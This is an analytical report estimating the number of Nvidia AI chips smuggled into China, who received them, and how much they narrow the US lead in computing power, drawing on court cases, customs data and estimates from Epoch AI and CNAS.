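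Nvidia disputes other evidence in the estimates. After visiting more warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips it could not find at first. But two data centre operators on its list of visited sites told Bloomberg that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, about two fifths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions should not be counted. That would noticeably lower the total through 2025 but hardly change the 2024 figure, because most of those chips were Blackwells.

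### Which guesses matter most

The table shows how much the two calculated totals change when one input varies and the others stay at their midpoints. The first three rows start from 144,000 chips of all kinds, and the last two start from 90,000 H100s.

| Input | Range | Resulting total for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales per seller | 204 to 12,000 chips | 19,000 to 1.1 million |
| Number of sellers | 38 to 150 | 73,000 to 286,000 |
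| Share of trade that passes through sellers | 96% to 57% | 123,000 to 207,000 |
| Detection rate | 80% to 10% | 28,000 to 224,000 |
| Accuracy of the allegations | 61% to 94% | 68,000 to 105,000 |

Sales per seller adds by far the most uncertainty to the first method's estimate, because its highest value is 59 times its lowest. The detection rate adds the most to the second. Most of the journalism has covered the number of sellers, but better information about that number would do little to narrow the range.

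A new case can also shift the medians quickly. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, after the Supermicro charges became public. Such a large change from one indictment is a good reason to give little weight to the difference between 140,000 and 169,000 chips for 2024.

The lower limit is firmer than the upper one. The 28,000 H100s on Epoch AI's list and the 8,500 or so in the Lui case total about 36,000 Hoppers, and the Supermicro shipments would add to that. Some of the allegations may fail in court and some of the chips moved in 2023 or 2025, but these figures would have to be quite wrong for the 2024 total to be much below 30,000. No comparable evidence sets an upper limit, and prices give only a hint. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than lawful ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which would suggest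 plentiful supply, but Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

A direct measurement would be possible if the US government kept a register of exported chips and inspected a random sample. CNAS's 2023 paper works out how many inspections this would take. If *N* of *S* exported chips have gone missing, the number needed to find at least one missing chip with probability *p* is:

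ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of a million chips abroad were smuggled, inspecting 229 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one smuggled chip. CNAS estimated that a full inspection programme would cost about $11 million a year, roughly the price of 40 of Lui's servers. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had no reliable record of where exported chips were supposed to be, so it could not have drawn a random sample to inspect.

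## Who received the smuggled chips?

Nobody has traced most of the smuggled chips to a final user. The clearest records point to Chinese universities and a few companies that own or rent out servers, but they cover only about 3,000 Hoppers. Unnamed sources say that Alibaba received some of the Supermicro servers, which Alibaba denies. The published cases include no such allegation against ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu. The largest planned purchase was of more than 115,000 chips for data centres in western China, but there is no public evidence that any arrived.

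Estimates of total smuggling don't help much in identifying the recipients, because they count chips before the chips reach a user. Middlemen handled the chips in every diversion case that Epoch AI found. Its charts of who owns the world's AI chips show Chinese customers for smuggled chips separately from official Chinese customers. A company that bought both H20s and smuggled H100s would belong to both groups, and Epoch AI does not know how much the groups overlap.

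It can be unclear which company received a smuggled server, because one company can own it, another can run the building that houses it, and a third can rent its computing power. Public records usually identify the owner but rarely the user.

| Possible recipient | Evidence | Hoppers documented | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Their own purchase records | Dozens at most | Strong |
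| Server rental and data centre companies | Tax invoices, loan filings, serial numbers | About 3,000, mostly in 2025 | Strong on who owned them, weak on who used them |
| Alibaba | Unnamed sources, contradicted by Alibaba | None | Moderate |
| ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu | Signs of strong demand | None | Very weak |
| DeepSeek | Analysts' estimates and officials' remarks | Only lawful H800s | Moderate |
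| State-backed centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai | Approvals and tenders | None | Strong for the plans, none for deliveries |

### Universities

The evidence on universities is good because it comes from the buyers' own paperwork, but the quantities are small. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in half a year of records, enough to fill seven servers. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) places the buyers in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. The sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. They included the chips in large orders covering many products and vendors, where US regulators are less likely to notice them.

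Four universities bought even older hardware, Supermicro servers with A100s, according to Techzine's *Supermicro servers in the hands of Chinese universities*. Beihang University got a workstation with four A100s, and the Harbin Institute of Technology got a system with eight for research on missiles, satellites and robotics. Both have ties to the Chinese military and are on the US export blacklist. A blacklisted university needs a US licence even for a weakened chip such as the H20, so it had little reason to choose one over a banned chip.

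### The allegation against Alibaba

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Company-1, the alleged front company in the Supermicro case, was the Bangkok firm OBON, and that Alibaba was one of several end customers for the $2.5 billion of servers OBON bought. The Star's reprint of the report, *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), attributes both claims to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro-tied execs used Thailand government entity to ship Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the servers included H200 systems. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing.

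Alibaba says it has no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and that it has never used banned Nvidia chips "at our data centers". The second claim would still be true if Alibaba had rented smuggled chips in someone else's data center.

The dates suggest that few of these servers reached Alibaba in 2024. Supermicro received nearly $100 million from Company-1 in the quarter ending June 2024. At $281,000 per server, the price Greg Lui paid, that would buy about 350 servers, or 2,800 chips, for all of OBON's end customers combined. Supermicro paused the shipments for an audit that October, and OBON's imports did not climb steeply until April and May 2025. By then some of the servers held Blackwell chips.

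Other evidence connects Alibaba to chips that stayed outside China. The Business Times reports that in late 2025 Alibaba executives and Jensen Huang visited a Malaysian data centre where Megaspeed engineers were working with Blackwell chips. Alibaba was more likely considering renting servers there than moving them to China, although Megaspeed is under investigation for diversion.

Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, describes Alibaba and Tencent as willing to pay almost any price for AI servers. That is evidence of demand, but the firms could also have met it lawfully, so I would not count it as evidence of smuggling.

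### Why a large cloud firm might buy, or not

A firm that wanted to train models had a good financial reason to buy smuggled chips. In the three large broker deals on Epoch AI's list, they cost $48,000 to $52,000 each. An H20 cost about $12,200 in 2024 but had only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so matching one H100 took about $82,000 of H20s. Smuggled chips were cheaper for training even at nearly double the normal price. For generating answers, the H20 was far cheaper, because about $10,000 of H20s provided as much memory bandwidth as one H100.

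The reasons not to buy smuggled chips were mostly about risk. Nvidia does not service or support them. A laboratory with one server can manage without that help, but a cloud firm that promises its customers a reliable service needs replacement parts and software support. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* infers from the size of the trade that sellers and buyers found some way to keep the machines running, so the lack of support was only a partial deterrent.

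Large firms also had lawful alternatives to smuggled chips. They could buy H20s until April 2025, and they could rent better chips abroad. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Epoch AI lists ByteDance among Oracle's AI cloud customers.

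These firms also had foreign business to lose. In 2023 and 2024 ByteDance ran TikTok around the world, and Alibaba and Baidu had shares listed in New York. Being blacklisted by the US could have damaged those businesses and cut off the firms' supply of lawful chips. Tencent, for example, would have risked a very large supply of H20s by buying a few thousand smuggled H100s.

By 2026 this caution was affecting the market. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Chinese AI companies were unwilling to hold restricted hardware on their own books. The B300 is a Blackwell chip. Many firms feared US sanctions and rented servers instead, at up to 190,000 yuan a month each, according to Particle News' *China B300 AI server prices hit $1 million after smuggling crackdown*. At that rent, a server bought for 7 million yuan on the black market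 would earn back its price in about three years.

An AI firm that rents servers in mainland China could depend on smuggled chips without buying any or having them on its books. Firms probably feared sanctions less in 2024, before the large prosecutions, so they may have been less careful then.

### Companies that own servers and rent them out

Sharetronic Data Technology, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, made the best-documented large purchase. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, tax invoices show that it sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary in May and June 2025 for $92 million. Each Supermicro server holds eight H100s or H200s, for a total of about 2,200 Hoppers. The contents of the Dell servers are less certain.

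The invoiced price averaged about $299,000 per server, only 6% more than Lui paid. This is a poor guide to what smuggled servers cost, because prices between a parent and its subsidiary may not reflect the market. The invoices are good evidence of the type of buyer, although they don't identify the customers who rented the machines.

Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* reports that distributors began selling B200s in May 2025 to data centres that serve Chinese AI groups. But some large buyers had no obvious connection to AI, such as the appliance maker that bought about 2,400 chips through the broker William. Nobody has established whether it used them itself.

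### The Shanghai data centre

In November 2026 Bloomberg found banned chips listed in the loan documents of companies at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai. The site has ties to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, which showed investors a rendering of it in 2024. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports the main findings. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* adds the H800 servers in the last row below.

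| Company | Hardware in the records | Financing |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Shuoyao | A GB300 rack with 72 Blackwells | 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank |
| Shanghai Kezhan | 32 servers with H200s and a Blackwell server | 90 million yuan from a leasing firm that a Shanghai government agency owns |
| Shanghai Longjie | Supermicro and Dell servers with Hoppers, number not given | 200 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank |
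| Shanghai Longteng | 22 Dell servers with H800s | Not reported |

The H200 and H800 servers are different machines from different makers, so their counts can be added. At eight chips each, the site has had at least 432 Hoppers. Longjie's loan of 200 million yuan suggests there were more. If a Hopper server was worth about 2 million yuan and servers were the only collateral, the loan would have required about 100 servers, or 800 chips. Some of those servers could be the 22 Dell servers from the last row.

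These findings are unusually solid. The borrowers had every reason to describe their collateral accurately, and Bloomberg matched the GB300 rack's serial number to a product of the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte then said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). A customs record from May 2025 lists an $11 million shipment to Kezhan, flown from Malaysia to Shanghai, as "storage chassis". The roughly 42 units cost $264,108 each, which is far too much for storage chassis but about right for Hopper servers.

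Dell sold the H800 servers to Aperia, the Singapore cloud company, but nobody has explained how they reached Shanghai. If they crossed the border before the October 2023 rule took effect, the transfer may have been lawful. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to the site, and both Megaspeed and Aperia deny wrongdoing.

Private companies owned the servers, but a leasing firm owned by a local government agency lent money against hardware at the site. An arm of the state therefore knew that restricted chips were in China and accepted them as collateral. The records don't show that Beijing directed any purchase.

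Local media describe the site as designed for up to 800,000 servers. There are 54 documented Hopper servers, or perhaps 150 counting the rest of Longjie's, which is at most about 0.02% of the planned number. The construction plans call for a level of computing power per unit of electricity that Chinese-made chips could hardly reach, so the developers apparently expected to get foreign ones.

### Four servers' worth of chips on China Telecom's network

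Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 B300s in October 2026 by looking for chip-monitoring software that operators had left open to the internet. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that the internet addresses belonged to China Telecom. China Telecom may not have bought the chips, because a carrier's addresses also cover its customers' machines, and any customer could own the four servers needed to hold 32 B300s.

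The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that Lava identified 4,724 Nvidia chips at Chinese addresses. Of these, 374 were Blackwells, and about 86% of those were in groups of eight, as in AI servers. Lava also cautioned that traffic can pass through a Chinese address while the hardware is in another country. Nvidia did not deny the findings and called smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

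The sample includes only operators who left their monitoring exposed, so it can't be scaled up to all of China. It suggests that Blackwells were running at several places in the country by late 2026, but it provides no evidence about Hopper purchases in 2024.

### The plans for Xinjiang and Qinghai

In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in China's far west, approved 39 data centre projects. Investors planned to equip them with more than 115,000 H100s or H200s. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* reported these plans, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings. The documents do not show how the investors would get chips they had no US licence to buy. Bloomberg reports that companies and officials declined to comment on this.

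The projects mixed state and private money. About 70% of the capacity, or 80,500 chips, was to go into one state-owned data centre in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The other 38 projects would average about 900 chips each. One investor was Nyocor, an energy company based in Tianjin. The Decoder reports that Nyocor's first phase called for 250 H100 servers, which would hold 2,000 chips, or less than 2% of the total.

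The intended users were probably AI companies elsewhere in China. The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that an employee of one of the largest investment firms in Yiwu said start-ups including DeepSeek had shown interest. That interest may not have led to contracts, and the employee had a project to promote.

That firm planned to invest about 5 billion yuan, roughly $700 million, in 2025 and 2026. Even if it spent all of that on chips at $50,000 each, it could buy only about 14,000. Filling the state-owned centre alone would cost $4 billion at that price. The one budget on record would therefore cover about a sixth of the chips planned for that centre, though other investors may have been paying for the rest.

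The Asia Business Daily's headline, which says that China had secured the chips, is wrong. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. It also found no evidence that smaller numbers of restricted chips had gone to centralised locations. The public record supports these figures for the two sites:

| Stage | Xinjiang and Qinghai | Yangtze River Delta Project, Shanghai |
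|---|---|---|
| Planned | More than 115,000 H100s or H200s in 39 projects | Up to 800,000 servers of unstated type |
| Under way | At least seven projects by June 2025 | Hardware installed |
| Documented deliveries | None | At least 54 Hopper servers and some Blackwells |
| Shown to be working | None | None |

The count of seven projects comes from RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, which includes projects that had started construction or secured tenders for AI computing services. A finished building could also use Huawei chips or lawful H20s, so construction progress is weak evidence about the supply of H100s.

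#### What US officials believed

In July 2025, American officials were sceptical that smugglers could supply the Xinjiang projects. None of the people familiar with US investigations whom Bloomberg interviewed had known about the projects, and they knew of no smuggling network sophisticated enough to get more than 100,000 chips and send them to one place. They did accept that there were banned chips in China, and Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, treated smuggling as an established fact. The official estimate at the time was about 25,000 restricted chips in all of China.

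Dent cites an October 2026 estimate of at least 115,000 smuggled chips, a scale that officials doubted in 2025. But the estimate covers all smuggled chips and doesn't confirm that any reached Xinjiang, and the Shanghai and Shenzhen records suggest many smaller deliveries spread among private companies.

#### Would the centres have been busy?

State support may have produced more data centres than China could use. Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review in March 2025 that developers announced more than 500 data centre projects in China in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 were running by the end of 2024. Chinese trade press reports she cited said that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was unused. That figure covers many kinds of chip.

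Tom's Hardware also noted that construction in Xinjiang continued while demand for AI computing was slowing. A centre without H100s would have found it harder to attract customers who wanted to train large models, so a lack of good chips may explain some of the idle capacity. None of this gives a utilisation rate for the Xinjiang sites.

#### Why the 115,000 can't be added to the smuggling totals

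Since the United States had licensed none of these chips, any that reached Xinjiang would have been smuggled. The estimates of smuggled chips already include those, whoever the final buyer was. Adding 115,000 to an estimate of 140,000 smuggled Hoppers for 2024 would count some chips twice and include others that may never have arrived. The dates also don't match, because the governments approved the projects at the very end of 2024.

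Epoch AI's median estimates imply about 280,000 smuggled Hoppers in 2024 and 2025 together. The Xinjiang and Qinghai projects would have needed about 40% of them, while competing with every other buyer in China.

### How many Hoppers does DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. People disagree about how many more Hoppers it has and whether they include H100s. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. A week later SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hoppers, including around 10,000 H800s and around 10,000 H100s, with H20s making up most of the rest.

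The mix halves the computing power. If the remaining 30,000 were all H20s, the total would be:

10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100-equivalents

SemiAnalysis did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check its numbers, and its H800 figure for DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with other estimates. Epoch AI's and Omdia's figures leave about 11,000 H800s for buyers other than Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. For SemiAnalysis's figure to be right, DeepSeek would have had to buy nearly all of those, leaving almost none for ByteDance. If the remainder was closer to its upper limit of 39,000, there would have been enough for both companies.

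Of the chips attributed to DeepSeek, only the H100s would suggest a breach of the export rules, and even those might not, because "access" could include chips rented abroad. If DeepSeek had 10,000 smuggled H100s, they would be about 7% of the Hoppers that Epoch AI estimates reached China illegally in 2024. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Quartz reported that Trump administration officials were investigating whether the company had obtained restricted chips through intermediaries.

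DeepSeek very likely had more than the 2,048 Hoppers it used to train V3, because it also needed chips during that training for experiments and for serving its users. The evidence that it had a large stock of smuggled H100s is much weaker, because it comes from one research firm's estimate and from officials who have not shown what their claims are based on.

The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), smugglers allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries that allowed their sale, waited until the sites had passed inspection, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* reports that The Information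 cited six unnamed sources and put the number at several thousand chips.

Nvidia called the story far-fetched. Three months later, US prosecutors alleged that the Supermicro defendants had fooled inspectors with thousands of dummy servers, which makes the method in the story much more plausible. The allegation does not link DeepSeek to that scheme, and it is not evidence of how many Hoppers the company held in 2024.

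## How far do smuggled chips narrow the gap?

In 2024 the five American cloud firms bought about 8 times as much Hopper computing power as China bought lawfully. Counting smuggled chips lowers that to about 5 times if half of them went to China's large cloud firms, about 4 times if all of them did, and about 2 times in the most extreme plausible case. Smuggling hardly changes the comparison for 2023 or the comparison of memory bandwidth.

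### The calculation for 2024

Each of the American firms' 1.2 million Hoppers counts as one H100-equivalent. China's H20s, rounded to one million, count as 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's more exact count gives 144,000, which changes the results only slightly. Crediting all the H20s to the cloud firms favours China, because start-ups and other companies bought some of them.

The lead then depends on the number of smuggled H100-equivalents and the share that reached the cloud firms:

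lead = 1,200,000 / (150,000 + share × smuggled)

With Epoch AI's median estimate of 159,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the three scenarios are:

- none went to cloud firms: 1,200,000 / 150,000 = 8.0
- half did: 1,200,000 / 229,500 = 5.2
- all did: 1,200,000 / 309,000 = 3.9

Counting the smuggled chips does not require lowering the American total. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia correctly attributed its sales to the hyperscalers, because most smuggled chips seem to have passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies.

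The table repeats the sum for the medians and the ends of the 90% intervals in both main estimates.

| Estimate of smuggling in 2024 | H100-equivalents | Lead if half went to cloud firms | Lead if all did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 0 | 8.0 to 1 | 8.0 to 1 |
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS), low end | 13,000 | 7.7 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, low end | 64,000 | 6.6 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS), median | 103,000 | 6.0 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |
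| Epoch AI, median | 159,000 | 5.2 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 419,000 | 3.3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS), high end | 599,000 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

Parity would have taken 1.05 million smuggled H100-equivalents, 6.6 times Epoch AI's median and well above the high end of either interval.

Counting the cloud firms' H20s more strictly widens the gap before smuggled chips are counted but changes it little once they are all included. The four large Chinese cloud firms probably bought around 660,000 H20s, equal to about 99,000 H100s, which gives the American firms a lead of 12 to 1 without smuggled chips. Adding half of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips cuts the lead to 6.7 to 1, and adding the full estimate cuts it to 4.7 to 1. With the higher American count of 1.48 million and the original Chinese count of 150,000, the three ratios are 9.9, 6.4 and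 4.8 to 1.

### Which scenario is likely?

The half scenario probably overstates how many smuggled chips China's large cloud firms owned. The documented owners are mostly universities and little-known rental companies, and the only large cloud firm that reporters have tied to smuggled servers is Alibaba, which denies it. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that Alibaba obtained the $510 million of servers that US prosecutors say went to China in spring 2025. Prosecutors have not publicly said that Alibaba obtained them, and the servers arrived after 2024. Counting them in 2024, and assuming they were all Hopper servers bought at the price Greg Lui paid, would add about 14,500 chips and cut the lead only from 8.0 to 7.3.

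Chinese AI developers could use more chips than they owned. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the filings, the servers' owner is a drone distributor, and its supplier was part of an online liquor business. Moonshot disputes the filings. If such arrangements were common in 2024, AI developers and perhaps cloud firms used many chips that are missing from every count of their purchases.

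At about $50,000 each, the price in the large broker deals, Epoch AI's median estimate of 169,000 smuggled chips would have cost roughly $8.5 billion. The high estimate of 440,000 would have cost $22 billion, nearly twice the $12 billion or so that China spent on H20s. Universities and small dealers could not have paid that much, so a total near the high end would imply that some very large companies were buying. The lack of evidence that most of those companies bought smuggled chips is therefore a reason to doubt the high estimate. This makes 2 to 1 the narrowest plausible American lead for 2024, and a lead of between 5 and 8 to 1 more likely.

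#### A check from trade data

Customs records offer evidence of smuggling that is independent of sellers' remarks and court cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

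At Lui's price of about $35,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 91,000 Hoppers. If all of them had arrived in 2024 and gone to cloud firms, the lead would have been 5 to 1. But many must have arrived in 2025, and some of the money probably paid for ordinary servers.

However, the records cover only one route, and they miss any server that smugglers declared as something else. Chip sellers told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to Grunewald and Fist. The trade data are therefore evidence that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled, but they don't show whether the 2024 total was nearer 100,000 or 200,000.

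### Why 2023 barely changes

The five American firms bought about 450,000 Hoppers in 2023, and Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s in China, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. Adding 3,000 smuggled H100s to the Chinese total, in line with the upper end of CNAS's guess, lowers the ratio to 3.8. Even adding 10,000, more than the later court cases suggest, would lower it only to 3.6.

Uncertainty about lawful sales matters more. If Nvidia sold 144,000 H800s, the upper end of Epoch AI's quarterly ranges, the ratio would be 3.1 with no smuggling.

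The effect is so small because the legal H800, which was on sale for nearly seven months by IFP's count, matched the H100's arithmetic speed. A smuggled H100 added as much computing power as one legal H800 in 2023, but as much as 6.7 legal H20s in 2024.

### Memory bandwidth

Generating answers depends on memory bandwidth, so a smuggled H100 was slightly less useful for it than a lawful H20. Epoch AI's median estimate is 169,000 smuggled chips. Counting them all as H100s, which overstates the bandwidth of the A100s among them, raises China's total memory bandwidth by 15%, from the equivalent of 1.15 million H100s to 1.32 million. The ratio of American to Chinese bandwidth falls from 1.04 to 0.91. The same chips roughly double China's arithmetic capacity.

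If a third of the American firms' chips were H200s, which have faster memory, the Chinese firms' lead in memory bandwidth shrinks from a ratio of 1.2:1 to about even. Smuggling could therefore determine which side is slightly ahead, but legally sold H20s had already brought the two close.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up a median of 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%, and 6% of its inference capacity, with a range of 1% to 30%. In the 2024 calculation, their 103,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about 40% of China's Hopper computing power. Their own shares are lower because they also count Huawei's AI chips, including 750,000 to 1.1 million that Huawei could assemble from parts made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

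### Countries instead of firms

Comparing the United States with China doesn't require knowing which Chinese company received the chips, because every chip that reached mainland China counts, whether a cloud firm or a university bought it. But the American total must then include buyers other than the five hyperscalers.

Adding the roughly 200,000 Hoppers that Data Center Dynamics reported for xAI and Tesla, and CoreWeave's 197,000 GPUs, brings the American total to about 1.6 million. Smaller American cloud companies and laboratories would raise it further, but there is no full count.

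Nvidia sold 2.67 million Hoppers outside China, which sets an upper limit on the American total. The smuggled Hoppers must be subtracted from this figure because Nvidia recorded them as sales to other countries. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 140,000 smuggled Hoppers, and its high estimate is about 395,000.

| 2024 buyers compared with all of China | No smuggling | Epoch AI's median | Epoch AI's high end |
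|---|---|---|---|
| Five American cloud firms | 8.0 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Those five plus xAI, Tesla and CoreWeave | 10.6 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Every buyer outside China | 17.8 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |

With the median estimate of smuggled chips included, the United States as a whole therefore led China by at least 5 to 1 and less than 8 to 1. Here a chip counts toward the country where its owner is based. American cloud firms also run data centres abroad, so the lead in chips on American soil would be smaller.

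### Epoch AI's judgement, and its later estimate

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (6 April 2026), Epoch AI judged that smuggling was unlikely to add up to the "millions of chips" needed to close much of the gap between Chinese companies and American hyperscalers. The judgement covered all leading AI chips, including Google's own, that companies had bought by the end of 2025. It relied on Grunewald and Fist's estimate of smuggling in 2024 and on reports that at least tens of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2025.

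Three weeks later, Epoch AI published a much larger estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimate for China's lawful Nvidia purchases since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents. China may therefore have obtained more Nvidia computing power through smuggling than through lawful purchases.

The later estimate can be added to the earlier totals, though the two positions appear to conflict. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's, so the world total was about 20 million. By Epoch AI's count, the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, or about 14.2 million. Epoch AI also says that 300,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of China's legal and domestically made supply, which implies a supply of about 1.2 million.

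| China's supply through 2025 | H100-equivalents | American hyperscalers' lead | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases and Chinese-made chips | 1.2 million | 12 to 1 | 13.0 million |
| Plus Epoch AI's median for smuggling | 1.9 million | 8 to 1 | 12.3 million |
| Plus Epoch AI's high end | 2.8 million | 5 to 1 | 11.4 million |

At the median estimate, smuggling gives China 55% more computing power but closes only 5% of the gap with the five American firms. At the high end, it more than doubles China's supply and closes 12% of the gap. Smuggled chips can outnumber lawful Nvidia chips because lawful sales to China were so small. Together, lawful and smuggled chips come to 1.06 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of what Google alone owned.

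The judgement holds better for the difference in chip numbers than for the ratio. A fall in the ratio from 12:1 to 8:1 is significant for a Chinese company trying to train a competitive model, and what counts as "significantly close" is a matter of opinion. In 2024, too, smuggled chips change the ratio more than the difference. If all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate went to cloud firms, the American lead would fall from 8:1 to 4:1, but the difference would shrink by only 15%, from 1.05 million H100-equivalents to 891,000.

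Smuggling also did not catch up with American buying. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled, from a median of 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, but that Nvidia's total shipments nearly tripled too. Meanwhile, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71%.

ChinaTalk's total for China is also 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it matches the last row of the table only by coincidence. It includes computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, and its 90% interval is 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

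### A larger estimate from December 2026

The strongest challenge to Epoch AI's judgement is a newer article, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The public part of the article doesn't give a number of chips, but Tom's Hardware divides the total power by each chip's power rating and gets about 1.5 million chips if they were all B200s, or 2.1 million if they were all H200s.

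The number of chips is about half as large if the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers and their networks. Epoch AI calculates from CoreWeave's disclosures that each Hopper needs about 1,470 watts when servers and networks are included, and it puts a B200 at about 2,080.

| What the 1.5 gigawatts covers | If all Hoppers | If all B200s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 2.1 million | 1.5 million | 2.1 to 3.8 million |
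| Servers and networks too | 1.0 million | 720,000 | 1.0 to 1.8 million |

The second reading overlaps with Epoch AI's interval for the end of 2025, while the first is well above it. Adding 3.8 million H100-equivalents to China's 1.2 million would cut the hyperscalers' lead at the end of 2025 to about 3 to 1, which would be hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's judgement. But that ratio is too favourable to China, because it counts chips smuggled up to December 2026 and American chips bought only up to the end of 2025.

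Much of Nanos and colleagues' public evidence also comes from 2026. They compare Taiwan's export records with China's import records, which list goods by where they were made, not by the last country they passed through. The average value of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests AI hardware. That value jumped in 2026, and they estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more for that year alone. Their estimate may well mean that smuggling has grown faster than Epoch AI expected, but it includes no separate figure for 2024 and is no reason to change that year's ratios.

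## What does a count of Hopper chips leave out?

A Hopper count leaves out the AMD and in-house chips that American firms use alongside Nvidia's, the chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies produce, and the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. In 2024, AMD and in-house chips roughly doubled the American total and Chinese-made chips more than doubled the Chinese one, so including both barely changes the American lead, which is 8 to 1 in lawful Hoppers. Renting narrowed the lead, but nobody has published a figure for how much Chinese firms rented in 2024.

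### AMD chips and American firms' own designs

Meta bought 173,000 MI300Xs from AMD, Omdia counted another 96,000 at Microsoft, and AMD's share of Oracle's purchases comes to about 38,000. At 1.32 H100-equivalents each, these 307,000 chips add about 405,000. Epoch AI puts the price of an MI300X at $10,000 to $15,000, so 307,000 of them would have cost $3.1 billion to $4.6 billion. That is believable because Epoch AI puts AMD's AI chip sales at more than $5 billion in 2024.

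Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also design their own AI chips, such as Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia. heise reports Omdia's estimates for 2024 as about 1.5 million chips each for Google and Meta, 1.3 million for Amazon and 200,000 for Microsoft. Each of these chips is slower than a Hopper, some many times slower, so the counts must be converted before they can be compared with Hopper counts.

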